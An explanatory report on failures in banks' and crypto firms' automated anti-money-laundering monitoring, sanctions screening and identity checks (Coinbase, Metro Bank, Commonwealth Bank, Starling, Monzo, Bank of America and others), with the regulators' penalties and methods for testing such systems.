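Software usually compares two pieces of text character by character. Suppose the list contains the address K7&Q2, but the software removes the symbol from the transaction record, leaving K7Q2. The two no longer match, so the scenario raises no alert. The system doesn't report an error either, because "no match" is also the correct result for nearly every innocent transaction.

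The faults dated from October 2020, when the scenarios first went into use. Coinbase Inc. found one in August 2021, and an outside firm found the other two during a validation in April 2022. Irish anti-money-laundering law had applied to Coinbase Europe since 23 April 2021. In the year that followed, the system failed to fully monitor 30,442,437 transactions worth about €176 billion, or 31% of the company's total. The other 16 scenarios worked as designed, so these transactions did receive some monitoring.

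### Three weeks to repair, three years to review

Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025) includes a statement from Coinbase that it fixed the errors within two to three weeks of detecting them. The dates in the settlement notice support this, but the fixes applied only to new transactions.

Coinbase Inc. then had to run the five scenarios over the old transactions. It finished in August 2022, later than planned, because the group had prioritized other regulatory problems at the American company. The rerun identified 184,790 transactions for further review. Nobody began that review until at least May 2023, and it ended in March 2025, almost three years after the last repair. Coinbase Europe filed 2,708 late reports, some of them more than three years after the transaction.

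The late reports concerned suspected ransomware, drug dealing and child sexual abuse material, among other things. The transactions in them were worth a little over €13 million, less than 0.01% of the €176 billion. The €176 billion therefore measures how much business the five scenarios failed to cover, not how much crime they missed. The central bank could not say whether any of the reported transactions resulted in an offence, and did not take this into account when setting the fine.

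Coinbase Europe was legally responsible for the monitoring, but Coinbase Inc. did not tell it about the faults when it found them. In February 2023 Coinbase Inc. sent a detailed document about the lookback, and Coinbase Europe asked no further questions until May. By then it had registered with the central bank, which knew that rapid growth had caused a backlog of alerts, but not that faults had prevented other alerts from appearing. On 19 October 2023 the directors heard that the backlog had been cleared. They learned of the faults eight days later, and the central bank did in November.

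The central bank calculated the fine from the company's average annual turnover:

- 7% of €417.2 million = €29.2 million
- plus 5% of that amount for the delay in telling the regulator = €30.7 million
- less 30% for settling = €21.5 million

The delay added only about €1 million to the final amount, which is a weak incentive for a firm to report a fault promptly.

### Testing with addresses already on the list

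A simple test before release would have exposed the special-character fault. Testers could have created an artificial transaction for every address on the lists, sent each one through the whole system and checked that it raised an alert. They could have automated the test because the correct result was always an alert.

Testers should use the whole list of addresses. If 1% of the addresses contain a special character, a random sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. Testers who invent a few tidy addresses may never include one.

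The artificial transactions also have to enter the system at the same point as real ones. If testers copy an address from the list straight into the comparison step, the two copies will be identical and the test will pass, even if the system would miss that address in a real transaction. Indirect dealings need their own test cases, in which the money passes through another address first. Without a description of the other two faults, we can't be sure this test would have caught them, but it should reveal any fault that stops a listed address from matching.

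### Metro Bank's mismatched dates

Metro Bank introduced automated monitoring on 6 June 2016. The system needed a customer record, an account record and a transaction record, and it rejected any transaction whose account record it did not already hold. The bank copied these records into the system in daily batches.

The FCA's final notice of November 2024 explains what went wrong when a customer opened an account and used it on the same day. The account record carried a date one day after the processing day, but the copying program looked for a date one day before it, so the program left the account out. The monitoring system then rejected the customer's transactions until something updated the account record.

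The error affected about 166,000 accounts and 46.7 million transactions, worth £31.6 billion. Other records were rejected for different or unknown reasons, and in total at least 60 million transactions worth £51 billion went unmonitored, about 6% of the bank's transactions. There was no basis for assuming that the missing accounts were low-risk, because a criminal who opens an account only to move money has good reason to use it immediately.

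Metro found the error in April 2019 while testing an upgrade to another system, and fixed it on 21 July. The number of rejected transactions fell from about 1.35 million that month to 438 in August. But the bank didn't start comparing the number of records sent with the number received until 17 December 2020, so it had no routine way of knowing before then that the fix had worked. JPMorgan lacked the same check. The FCA treats 17 December 2020 as the end of the failure, four and a half years after the system's launch.

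The monitoring system could not process old transactions, so Metro had to recreate its scenarios elsewhere for a lookback. This work also contained a coding error, which Metro's own audit found. Correcting it produced 4,946 more alerts. The lookback ended in March 2022 with 153 additional suspicious activity reports. Metro had already filed 1,403 reports on the customers concerned. The fine was £16.7 million after a discount for settling.

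### The staff who saw the rejected records

Metro's error did leave some trace, because the system put rejected records, which staff called "Bad Data", in folders with a note of the reason. A team repaired some of the customer records, but nobody was assigned to deal with rejected transactions.

In 2017 staff took their concerns to a senior member of the committee that oversaw financial crime. In January 2018 the committee agreed to a review that could have substantiated the concern, then deleted the decision from its minutes because the concern "had not yet been substantiated".

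By April 2018, staff had warned in a detailed report that the bank never compared its source records with those in the monitoring system, so a record that was not extracted "may fail silently". This had happened to the account records. Staff also reported that under 0.5% of customers were missing from the monitoring system, but that it had rejected 10.8% of transactions in March. This was a clue to the cause, because faulty customer records alone were unlikely to explain such a large difference.

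However, part of the difference was harmless. It came from the bank's own internal transactions, which the system rejected because it held no matching accounts. Nobody could tell how many of the rejected transactions belonged to customers, and Metro took until December 2020 to remove the internal ones from the feed.

Another committee ranked Bad Data among its top five risks in May 2018 and assigned a junior employee to find out who should manage it. In August, when that employee was about to move to another team, the committee stopped tracking the matter. Metro found the date error eight months later.

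*Metro Bank*, a commentary by the law firm Hickman & Rose, points to a recurring problem with the data fed into British banks' monitoring systems. It notes that the FCA had also criticised automated monitoring at NatWest, HSBC and Santander within about three years.

### Commonwealth Bank's third transaction code

Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more within ten business days. In May 2012 Commonwealth Bank introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them immediately. The bank's reporting program searched for deposits with transaction code 5022 or 4013. The program worked when the bank tested it at launch.

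The agreed facts in Commonwealth Bank of Australia's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) explain how the reporting program stopped working. In November 2012, the bank introduced a third code, 5000, for certain cash deposits to get rid of an error message that customers who deposited only cash were seeing in online banking. Nobody added the code to the reporting program's search, and over almost three years the bank failed to file 53,506 reports on time, covering A$624.7 million.

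The Australian financial intelligence agency, AUSTRAC, noticed the missing reports in August 2015, when it could not find the separate cash reports required for two large cash deposits that the bank had mentioned in a suspicious activity report. The bank filed all the missing reports within about six weeks, far faster than Coinbase, partly because a cash report requires no judgement about whether the customer is suspicious.

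This fault arose after release, so the bank needed to repeat the test after every change, including changes to other systems that used the same codes. This practice, called regression testing, would have meant making a test deposit of A$10,000 in each way the machines allowed and checking that each deposit produced a report.

A second error affected the bank's transaction monitoring. In October 2012, while merging data from two systems, the bank left the field for account type (personal or commercial) blank on 778,370 accounts. Some monitoring scenarios depended on that field. If one rule applies to personal accounts and another to commercial accounts, both can skip an account with a blank field without causing an error. A third rule that reports any account not marked as either would expose the problem. The bank found the error in June 2014 but did not restore monitoring on every affected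 account until October 2015, and nobody knows how many transactions it missed.

In *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia approved a penalty of A$700 million and found that none of the violations was deliberate. Banking Day's *CBA pays $700m to shut down money laundering case* attributes A$125 million of the penalty to the late cash reports and A$100 million to the unmonitored accounts. Most of the penalty was for other failings.

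### When silence should raise an alarm

When a scenario produces no alerts for a week, firms have little reason to ask whether it has broken, because the lack of alerts suggests that no customer did anything suspicious and saves investigators work.

They can use a simple calculation to decide when to check. If alerts arrive at random and independently, at an average of λ per week, the chance of a week with none is e^(−λ). For a scenario that normally raises three alerts a week:

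- one silent week: e^(−3) ≈ 5%
- two silent weeks in a row: e^(−6) ≈ 0.25%

A working scenario will therefore be silent for a week two or three times a year, but two particular weeks in a row will both be silent only about once in 400 times. The firm can set the system to raise an alarm whenever a scenario has been silent for long enough to have missed about six expected alerts:

| Normal rate | Chance of a week with no alerts | Silence before the alarm |
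|---|---|---|
| 20 a week | Practically zero | About 2 days |
| 3 a week | 5% | 2 weeks |
| 1 a week | 37% | 6 weeks |
| 1 a month | 79% | 6 months |

A working scenario can also set off the alarm. Suppose there was a one in 1,000 chance that the scenario broke just before the silence began. The probability that it is broken is then about 2% after one silent week, 29% after two and 89% after three. Checking a scenario takes far less time than a lookback of several years, so a 29% chance is enough reason to check.

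### Where the check fails

This alarm would probably not have caught the faults at Coinbase, Metro or Commonwealth Bank, because each firm's system lost only part of its input. Suppose one of Coinbase's scenarios should have raised three alerts a week but lost 31% of them. It would still raise about two, and the chance of a week with no alerts would rise only from 5% to 13%. Metro's system missed about 6% of transactions. A scenario that normally raised 100 alerts a week would have dropped to 94, within the ordinary variation of about 10 either way.

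About 95% of the reports due from Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines were late, but the other 5% still came to roughly 19 a week. The late reports were also only 2.3% of all the cash reports the bank filed, so the overall total would have looked normal while they were missing. A better check would have been to compare the number of reports from the machines with the number of machine deposits of A$10,000 or more in the bank's ledger.

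The alarm also depends on knowing a scenario's normal rate. Coinbase's and Metro's faults were present from the first day, so any rate the firms measured would have been too low. A firm that keeps recalculating the rate from recent weeks will also come to accept a gradual decline as normal.

Real alerts also often arrive in clusters. One customer may set off ten in a day, then a quiet month may follow, and the formula will produce too many false alarms. For scenarios that rarely raise an alert, the wait is too long to be useful.

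A firm can cover some of these gaps by sending an artificial transaction through each scenario every week. If one fails to raise an alert, the firm learns of the fault within days, without knowing the normal rate. But the test covers only the kinds of transaction that testers think to include. At Metro, the date error affected only accounts that customers had used on the day they opened them, so a test payment from an account in regular use for years could have raised its alert every week without revealing the error.

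## Starling, MidFirst and Bank of Scotland: sanctions screening and bought-in software

Sanctions screening should be easier to test than transaction monitoring, because governments publish the names it has to find. Yet for five and a half years Starling, an app-based British bank, checked its individual customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list. Other firms in this section relied on a supplier's software and misunderstood what it did.

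### How software compares names

A sanctions list gives names and known aliases, often with dates of birth, addresses or company numbers. A search for exact matches can miss listed names because customers abbreviate their names, clerks mistype them, and a name transliterated from another alphabet can have several correct spellings. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, warns that such variations make it hard to decide what counts as a "true match". Screening software therefore often uses "fuzzy" matching, which calculates how similar two names are and raises an alert if the score reaches a threshold.

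One common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one name into the other. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Sanctions Screening*, a supplier's guide, lists it alongside phonetic matching, which compares how names sound. A simple score based on edit distance is:

- similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer name)

In February 2015 OFAC listed SIS, a Slovenian company that sold apps through Apple's App Store, as a narcotics trafficker. Apple screened its developers the same day but missed SIS. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple said its tool had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd".

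OFAC does not describe how Apple's tool scored names, but edit distance can illustrate the problem. The table compares the listed name with Apple's record and with SMS DOO, an innocent company invented for this example.

| Preparation of both names | Edits needed for SIS DOO | Similarity of SIS DOO | Similarity of SMS DOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 40% | 30% |
| Convert to lower case | 3 | 70% | 60% |
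| Also remove full stops | 0 | 100% | 86% |
| Also remove the company suffix | 0 | 100% | 67% |

If the names aren't prepared first, the software has to replace three capital letters and insert three full stops to match them, so the similarity is 1 − 6/10 = 40%. At a threshold of 85%, it misses SIS until it ignores the full stops. It then also raises an alert on SMS, because the two names share a suffix. Removing the suffix stops the false alert on SMS and keeps the correct match on SIS.

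Osterrieder (2026), in teaching material on screening, calls the threshold a policy choice between operational capacity and legal risk. A firm faces that trade-off if it changes only the threshold. Lowering it to 40% would have caught SIS but also flagged a great many unrelated names. Cleaning the names before comparing them reduces both misses and false alarms.

Apple could also have identified SIS by its address, which matched the one OFAC had published. Apple had the full name of SIS's owner, who was also on OFAC's list, but it screened only people recorded as "developers" and the owner was an "account administrator". Apple found SIS in February 2017, after improving its tool, and paid $466,912 to settle. It then reconfigured the tool to handle capitals, spelling variations and national company suffixes, and introduced an annual review of its logic.

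### Starling's 39 names

Starling grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. According to the FCA's final notice of September 2024, a misconfiguration dating from 20 July 2017 caused the bank's system to compare individual customers only with people on the sanctions list who had UK citizenship or residency, which left out nearly 99% of the list.

Compliance staff found the fault in January 2023, during a review of the bank's whole screening process. The system had raised no sanctions alerts on individual customers since 1 July 2022. Starling corrected the setting and rescreened 3.5 million customers in two weeks, which produced about 48,000 alerts. At that rate, a working system would have raised about 14 alerts for every 1,000 new customers, so seven months without any should have been easy to notice. But the bank produced no internal reports on the number of sanctions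 alerts.

Most of the 48,000 were presumably false alarms, but Starling found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

The FCA had described the gap almost two years before Starling's staff found it. In March 2021 it told Starling that the bank was screening customers only against people known to live in the UK or have links to it, contrary to the bank's own policy. The FCA added that Starling had accepted, with little justification, the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to the UK unnoticed. The final notice does not explain how a risk the bank accepted in 2021 came to be discovered as a misconfiguration in 2023. Staff may have treated an old setting as a considered policy.

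Starling had no formal method for testing its screening and no record of having tested it. If the bank had picked one name at random from the list and entered it as a customer, the test would have had a 98.7% chance of exposing the fault.

The review also found that Starling rescreened its customers only every 14 days, an interval left over from when it was much smaller. It checked payments with a tool designed for screening customers, and did not check all international payments. A lookback over nearly four million payments generated about 796,000 alerts and revealed potential sanctions breaches.

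The fine also covered Starling's breach of an agreement not to open accounts for high-risk customers, which it made in September 2021 after the FCA raised concerns about its controls. It then opened 54,359 accounts for 49,183 such customers. Consultants later found that nobody had told the engineers who had to change the bank's systems about the restriction, and that senior managers disagreed about who was responsible for it. The bank paid £28.96 million after a 30% discount for settling. It accepted the findings and apologised (Starling Bank, 2024).

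### Bank of Scotland and the spelling in a passport

On 6 February 2023 a person under UK sanctions used a British passport to open an account at Halifax, a division of Bank of Scotland. *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), the penalty notice from Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), reports that the name on the passport differed from the one on the official sanctions list. The first name had one changed letter and one extra letter, the middle name was missing, and the surname had one changed letter. These letter changes are common when transliterating Russian names.

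An invented name with the same differences shows their effect on the score. The list has "Vitaly Andreevich Vasyanin" and the passport has "Vitalii Vasianin":

- comparing the full names: 12 edits, 26 characters, similarity 54%
- ignoring the middle name: 3 edits, 16 characters, similarity 81%
- also treating "y" and "i" as the same letter: 1 edit, 16 characters, similarity 94%

With a threshold of 85%, only the last comparison raises an alert.

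Bank of Scotland already had the passport spelling in another system. Its parent, Lloyds Banking Group, had bought a commercial list of politically exposed persons (people who hold or have held prominent public positions and need closer checks), which included that spelling. Screening against this list produced an alert the day after the account opened. But Lloyds had not bought a commercial list for sanctions screening or copied the spelling into its sanctions screening system.

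A member of staff began reviewing the alert on 20 February and found that the customer had been under sanctions. The reviewer wrongly concluded that both Britain and the EU had removed the person from their lists, when only the EU had. The bank had not explicitly instructed staff to pass every possible sanctions link to the specialist team. It restricted the account on 24 February, after an investigation of a related account.

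Of the £76,000 paid into the account, £75,000 arrived between 20 and 24 February, after another control had caught what the software missed and a person had misread the result. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), a blog post on the case, advises firms to make sure front-line staff know when to escalate a concern, whom to contact and how.

OFSI imposed a penalty of £160,000 in November 2025, having halved the amount because the bank reported the breach promptly, and published it in January 2026. Retail Banker International reported that the bank called the breach a "one-off, isolated matter" and that the official list did not include the passport spelling as an alias. The omission is a reasonable point in the bank's favour, since one part of the British government had issued the passport and another kept the list. OFSI does not require firms to buy commercial lists, but it expects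 those with greater exposure to sanctions to add to the official one. The bank already held the missing spelling, and OFSI counted this against it.

### MidFirst's monthly check

OFAC added two customers of MidFirst Bank, in Oklahoma City, to its sanctions list at 12:36 p.m. on 21 September 2020. Before 6 p.m. that day, the bank had processed five transactions for them worth $604,000. Another 29 transactions, worth $9,879, went through before the bank blocked their accounts on 5 October, when its screening supplier told it of the listing.

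OFAC (2022) found that MidFirst had misunderstood its contract. Every day the supplier screened new customers and existing customers whose details had changed, but it screened the whole customer base only once a month. MidFirst believed the daily check covered everyone. The bank's own check was also monthly.

Even the nightly check MidFirst thought it had bought might have come too late to prevent most of the damage, because about 98% of the money moved within six hours of the listing. To catch such transactions, a bank has to rescreen its customers whenever the list changes. MidFirst began doing this by hand in November 2020.

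OFAC issued a formal finding of violation but did not fine MidFirst. It considered that the bank had reason to know how often its supplier rescreened existing accounts. The lawyer John Smith, quoted by Morrison Foerster (2022), thought OFAC wanted every bank to call its supplier and ask how often it did this.

### Faults in the product or the service

Cobham Holdings, a supplier to the aviation and defence industries, had chosen a suitable setting for its sanctions screening software, but the setting did not work as its name implied. A Cobham subsidiary was selling electronic parts, through distributors, to the Russian company Almaz Antey Telecommunications. OFAC blocked that company's majority owner, JSC Almaz-Antey, in July 2014. Two weeks later the subsidiary screened the buyer before sending a shipment worth $745,322 and got no warning. OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 27,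 2018* (2018) reports that Cobham had set the search to "fuzzy", but the software still returned only entries containing every word in the search. It missed JSC Almaz-Antey because the search included "Telecom", which was not in the list entry. Cobham paid $87,507 and replaced the software.

JPMorgan Chase had a similar problem from about 2007 to 2013, when it used a supplier's system that failed to match customers with listed people if their names had hyphens, initials or additional middle or last names. The bank had identified weaknesses by September 2010 and made several improvements, but it took more than three years to solve the problem fully. When it rescreened 188 million client records through a new system in 2013, it found six sanctioned customers. In *Enforcement Information for October 5, 2018* (2018), OFAC criticised the bank for having no adequate temporary controls while the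 problem remained, but imposed no fine for this failure.

The cryptocurrency exchange Bittrex used a screening service that covered only part of its legal duties. From February 2016, a supplier checked transactions against lists of sanctioned names. US sanctions also prohibit most business with people in certain places, such as Iran and Crimea, but nobody was checking customers' locations, even when a customer had presented an Iranian passport. Bittrex realised this only when it received a subpoena in October 2017, according to OFAC (2022). Its $24.3 million settlement also covered nearly two years in which it had no sanctions programme.

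### The suppliers' argument and its limits

Suppliers can argue that their clients choose the lists, the thresholds and the data to be screened, so a poor result may reflect those choices. AML Analytics (2026), which tests screening systems for regulators, supports this, holding that test results reflect how a firm has configured and used a system rather than who supplied it. Dias, writing for LSEG, which sells the World-Check screening database, argues that the regulated firm remains accountable whatever outside providers it uses. LSEG has a commercial interest in that position, but regulators agree with it.

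The cases only partly support the suppliers. Apple solved its problem by reconfiguring its existing tool, but Cobham could not have found its problem by looking at the settings, because "fuzzy" was already selected.

The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), which draws on assessments of more than 150 firms since 2022, found fault with both firms and their suppliers. Some firms had kept a supplier's old settings without reassessing them, and lists provided by suppliers contained errors and omissions. Some systems excluded one-word names by default. Others could not process very long names and failed without raising an alert. In several cases, firms had to ask the supplier why a whole category of names had produced no match, so they cannot fairly be said to have chosen a limitation they did not know about.

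A supplier has reasons to keep its matching method secret, since competitors could copy it and criminals could learn which spellings get through. A contract may therefore give the bank no right to inspect the code, and a small bank has little power to negotiate a better one. However, a firm could have found most of the faults in this section without seeing any code:

| Firm | What it could have asked | What it could have tested |
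|---|---|---|
| Apple | What does the tool ignore when it compares names? | Listed names with different capitals, punctuation and suffixes |
| Starling | Which people on the list does the system leave out? | Every name on the list |
| MidFirst | How soon after a list change do you check existing customers? | The date of each customer's last check against the date of the latest list change |
| Cobham | What does the "fuzzy" setting change? | A listed name with one extra word |
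| Bittrex | Which sanctions rules does the service not cover? | An artificial customer with an address in Iran |

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle once a test has failed. The bank knows the system missed a name, but it may not know why, so it cannot tell which other names the system might miss. An update from the supplier can also make earlier test results obsolete. The FCA recommends retesting after any material change to the lists or the system. It also recommends contracts that specify how often the supplier updates its data and to what standard.

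Some omissions from screening are legitimate. For example, Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, says in its guidance that an institution may choose not to screen against "weak aliases", meaning names too vague or common to be much use, if it records its reasons and has other controls. The bank considers it poor practice to leave out the same aliases without documenting the decision or assessing the risk.

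Regulators hold the firm responsible because sanctions law prohibits the dealing itself, and the firm is the one dealing with the customer. In the Bank of Scotland case, OFSI treated the conduct of the parent company's compliance staff as the bank's own, and it applies the same principle to other third parties. In a speech published by AML Intelligence, the FCA told firms that they "simply cannot outsource risk calibration". Another reason is that banks would have little incentive to find out whether a product worked if buying it were enough to satisfy the law.

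The disadvantage is that a fault in a popular product affects many clients, and each has to discover it separately. A regulator that tests many firms can more easily notice that they all miss the same names.

### Testing with planted names

In a planted-name test, a regulator or an outside tester runs names through a firm's screening system and counts how many raise an alert. Firms need such tests because real matches are usually too rare to show whether a system works. Among firms that told the FCA they screened their customers, 95% had found no true match since 2022, which is also what a firm with a broken system would report.

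Guernsey's regulator tested sanctions screening with a file of 10,100 names (GFSC, 2022). It contained 5,000 names exactly as they appear on sanctions lists, 5,000 listed names altered by testers, and 100 "clean" names that were on no list. The exact names show whether a system has the whole list and can read it. The altered names test fuzzy matching. The clean names reveal whether a firm has cheated, for example by setting its system to flag everything.

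The 100 clean names are a weak check on false alarms. If a system wrongly flags 1% of ordinary customers, it has a 37% chance (0.99^100) of flagging none of them. At a bank with Starling's 3.5 million customers, the same system would raise 35,000 false alerts.

Scores can improve considerably between tests. AML Analytics (2025), which ran tests at 30 institutions in South Africa, reports that their systems caught an average of 83% of exact names and 70% of altered names in 2014. By 2017 the averages were 93% and 89%. Some of the improvement may have come from firms preparing for a test they had seen before, and AML Analytics has an interest in showing that its tests work.

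According to the FCA, 90% of alerts for exact names and 75% of alerts for slightly altered names across its own tests identified the right person or organisation. Read literally, these figures measure precision, so they do not show how many test names raised no alert.

An overall score can also hide a serious gap. If 50 of 5,000 names consist of a single word and the system misses all of them, it can still score 99%. Testers need to report results separately for each type of name. They also need to alter the names in realistic ways. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) used an algorithm to alter the names in its test of 30 institutions. A system that can match names with randomly deleted letters may still miss a Russian name transliterated differently.

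Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, tested 17 firms in their own test environments, which had to mimic their live systems. If a setting differs between the two, a firm can pass the test while its live system fails.

Testing the software with a one-off file of names would not have revealed that MidFirst's supplier rarely rescreened existing customers, that Bittrex ignored customers' locations, or that a firm's data feed left some customers out. To check for MidFirst's problem, a tester could add a fictitious customer to the existing customer base, put the same name on the watchlist, and measure how long the alert takes to appear.

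Most planted-name tests also check only whether the system raises an alert. At Bank of Scotland, testing with an altered name might have exposed the weakness in the matching, but not the reviewer's mistake two weeks later. To test the review as well, a bank can mix artificial alerts with real ones, without telling reviewers which are which, and see whether they restrict the account.

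## Identity and fraud checks: Robinhood, Monzo and Bank of America's benefit cards

Sanctions screening is of little use if the customer has given a false name. The American broker Robinhood and the British bank Monzo opened accounts for people whose identity or address they had not properly checked. Bank of America made the opposite error in 2020 and 2021, when its automated fraud filter cut unemployed people off from benefits they were entitled to.

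### Robinhood's automatic approvals

FINRA has twice penalised the share-trading app Robinhood, partly over its customer identification programme, the procedure a US broker uses to verify who is opening an account. In 2021 the firm agreed to pay a $57 million fine and $12.6 million in restitution, Investment Executive reports. It also had to get an outside party to certify that it had fixed the problems. The settlement covered many other charges, including failing to report tens of thousands of customer complaints to FINRA, so the fine does not show how seriously FINRA took the identity checks.

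The second settlement, in March 2025, gives a better idea of the scale. According to SteelEye's *Robinhood Fine*, a summary by a company that sells compliance software, Robinhood approved about 14 million accounts between November 2018 and August 2020 through an automated process that sometimes ignored signs of identity fraud. A lookback found about two million accounts that needed further review. Robinhood closed more than 100,000 of them because it could not verify the customers' identities:

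- share needing further review = 2 million / 14 million ≈ 14%
- share closed = 100,000 / 14 million ≈ 0.7%

The 100,000 closures don't show how many accounts belonged to impostors, because an honest customer who had stopped using the app and ignored a request for documents could have lost an account, and an impostor with good documents could have kept one. FINRA said only that Robinhood had opened "thousands" of accounts without reasonably verifying the customer's identity. Robinhood approved all these accounts before the 2021 settlement, so the approvals are not evidence that it relapsed afterward.

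Until October 2020, Robinhood also lacked adequate controls to detect when a customer linked somebody else's bank account. SteelEye counts more than 19,000 such links, through which over $300 million moved. The 2025 fine was $26 million, but it covered two Robinhood companies and many unrelated rules. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges.

### Repeating a check until it passes

In a smaller case, an online broker's automated process could approve applications it had already rejected. The broker settled with FINRA for $450,000 in March 2026 (Orrick, 2026). When its system rejected an application or could not reach a result, the firm ran more automated reviews that did not address why the application had failed, according to FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Customer Identification and Identity Theft Prevention Program*. The firm also approved about 350 applicants who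 had given only the last four digits of their Social Security numbers. It wrongly believed that its supplier was checking the full numbers, much as MidFirst had misunderstood how often its supplier rescreened customers.

Suppose each automated review wrongly passes 10% of false identities, independently of the others. If the firm accepts anyone who passes at least one of three reviews, it lets in 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of false identities. If it requires all three, it lets in 0.1³ = 0.1%, but turns away more honest applicants. Real reviews often use the same data and make the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller. A further review is most useful when it addresses the reason for the first failure, for example by asking for the missing digits.

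### Monzo's missing address check

Monzo, an app-based bank, grew from about 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. It wanted people to open accounts quickly, with minimal "friction". Applicants sent a selfie video, which Monzo compared with the photograph on their identity document. Monzo also compared their name, date of birth and address with the records of credit reference agencies. But the FCA found in its final notice of July 2025 that applicants did not have to pass this second check from early 2019 until July 2020.

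Monzo's only automatic control on addresses was that they had to have a UK postcode. Customers gave their address as Buckingham Palace, 10 Downing Street or Monzo's own office. Some attached a UK postcode to a foreign address, and others gave a UK address and soon afterwards ordered a replacement card to another country. Monzo had advertised on its website that it did not verify addresses. Its policy was to serve only UK residents, but in May 2020 it told the FCA it doubted whether all its customers were in the UK.

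Monzo had dropped the address check after deciding that failing it was not a reliable sign of criminality. About 20% of existing customers had failed it, compared with 47% of those Monzo considered higher-risk. A customer who failed was therefore 2.35 times (0.47 / 0.20) as likely as the average customer to be higher-risk. If 3% of all customers were higher-risk, about 7% of those who failed would be.

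Monzo was therefore right not to treat a failed check as proof of bad intent, but it could have asked customers who failed for evidence of their address. The check also helped establish where customers lived, and Monzo had no substitute for that. The FCA accepts that omitting the check did not contradict the official guidance of the time.

A selfie check compares two images that the applicant supplies. Someone who can make a convincing false document and a matching video could pass it under an invented identity, and generative AI makes both easier to produce. Forged images do not change a credit agency's records, so the address check provides some independent protection. But that check alone would not stop a thief who used a real person's name, date of birth and address, which is a good reason to require both.

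Monzo was also slow to use Cifas, a service through which British firms share records of suspected fraud. In August 2018 Monzo compared a random sample of 69,685 customers with the Cifas database, and 8.72% of them (about 6,100 people) matched. Cifas considered this a high rate. Monzo did not start checking new applicants against the database until July 2020.

Monzo relied on transaction monitoring to make up for its limited checks at account opening. But it did not ask customers about their occupation or how they planned to use the account, so it had little basis to judge whether a payment was unusual. In the first half of 2019, 45% of monitoring alerts ended as "undecided". An outside reviewer later examined 30 cases that staff had not escalated and disagreed with the outcome in 14.

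### Monzo's breached restriction

In August 2020 Monzo agreed to a ban on opening accounts for high-risk customers. It broke the agreement, as Starling did with a similar limit it accepted a year later. By June 2022 Monzo had opened 33,039 accounts in breach, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. For the other 6,714, it had skipped additional steps or failed to keep records that the restriction required.

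Monzo also failed to apply some of its new controls, or applied them to incorrect information, in cases involving 167,444 accounts. It estimated that this may have let in 34,262 high-risk customers. Some of these cases overlap with the breaches already counted, so the two figures for high-risk customers should not be added together.

Many of the accounts came through routes that the new controls did not cover, such as applications already in progress and reopened accounts. Some staff responsible for testing the controls did not know that they had to satisfy the restriction. In February 2021 Monzo told the FCA it had found no systemic problems, but by September its own review had found more breaches.

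The FCA fined Monzo £21.1 million after a 30% discount. It was the FCA's tenth fine in four years against a bank for poor financial crime controls. Based on Monzo's revenue from the affected accounts, the penalty for breaching the restriction would have been only £805,250 before the discount. The FCA added £10 million, partly because firms might otherwise decide that growth was worth the risk of a penalty.

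### Bank of America's fraud filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states through prepaid debit cards. When a cardholder reports a payment they did not make, US law requires the bank to investigate in good faith. Until late September 2020, the bank's investigations could include comparing the payment's location with the cardholder's home and habits, reviewing cash-machine footage and contacting the cardholder.

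Claims surged in the summer of 2020. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, acknowledged in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement* (2022) that some were false. Thieves were stealing from legitimate cardholders, but criminals who had obtained benefits were also filing false claims to get more money.

On 28 September 2020 Bank of America introduced a filter with three indicators. If a claim met any one of them, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred and intended to freeze the account. Staff no longer took the investigative steps they had previously taken on such claims, according to the CFPB's consent order of July 2022. The CFPB does not name the indicators in its findings.

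The bank knew that the filter alone could not establish fraud. In an internal presentation that month, it acknowledged that this would require a detailed review of individual accounts, which it called "unmanageable" at the current volume. U.S. Bank also had too few investigators, but it responded by ignoring alerts, while Bank of America acted on them without investigating.

Cardholders with a frozen account could not withdraw their benefits or receive new ones. Some waited months, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession. In California, customers generally had to prove their identity again to the state's employment department, which the bank had not told about the filter. In August 2020 the department was answering and resolving only 1% of incoming calls. The bank also applied the filter to more than 11,000 California claims that it had already investigated and paid, and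 took the money back.

In March 2021 Bank of America began blocking cards instead of freezing accounts, so customers could regain access by proving their identity. It continued to reject claims based on the fraud filter's result alone until 8 June. The CFPB counted about 188,000 claims that the bank had wrongly rejected in this way.

The CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million, and the OCC (2022) fined it $125 million. The bank also had to compensate customers for disputed payments it had wrongly refused to refund, and pay them a lump sum for the harm of losing access to their accounts. Customers with larger losses could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The CFPB expected the redress to total hundreds of millions of dollars. The bank neither admitted nor denied the CFPB's findings.

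### Why an accurate filter flags so many honest people

The CFPB did not publish how many false claims the filter correctly stopped, so its precision is unknown. But even a filter that seems accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Take 10,000 accounts, of which 5% are fraudulent, and an invented filter that catches 95% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest customers:

- fraudulent accounts flagged = 0.95 × 500 = 475
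- honest accounts flagged = 0.10 × 9,500 = 950
- share of flags that are right = 475 / (475 + 950) = one in three

Honest customers outnumber fraudsters by 19 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the fraud does. The share of accounts that are fraudulent is called the base rate, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Base rate | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
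|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 990 | 9% |
| 5% | 475 | 950 | 33% |
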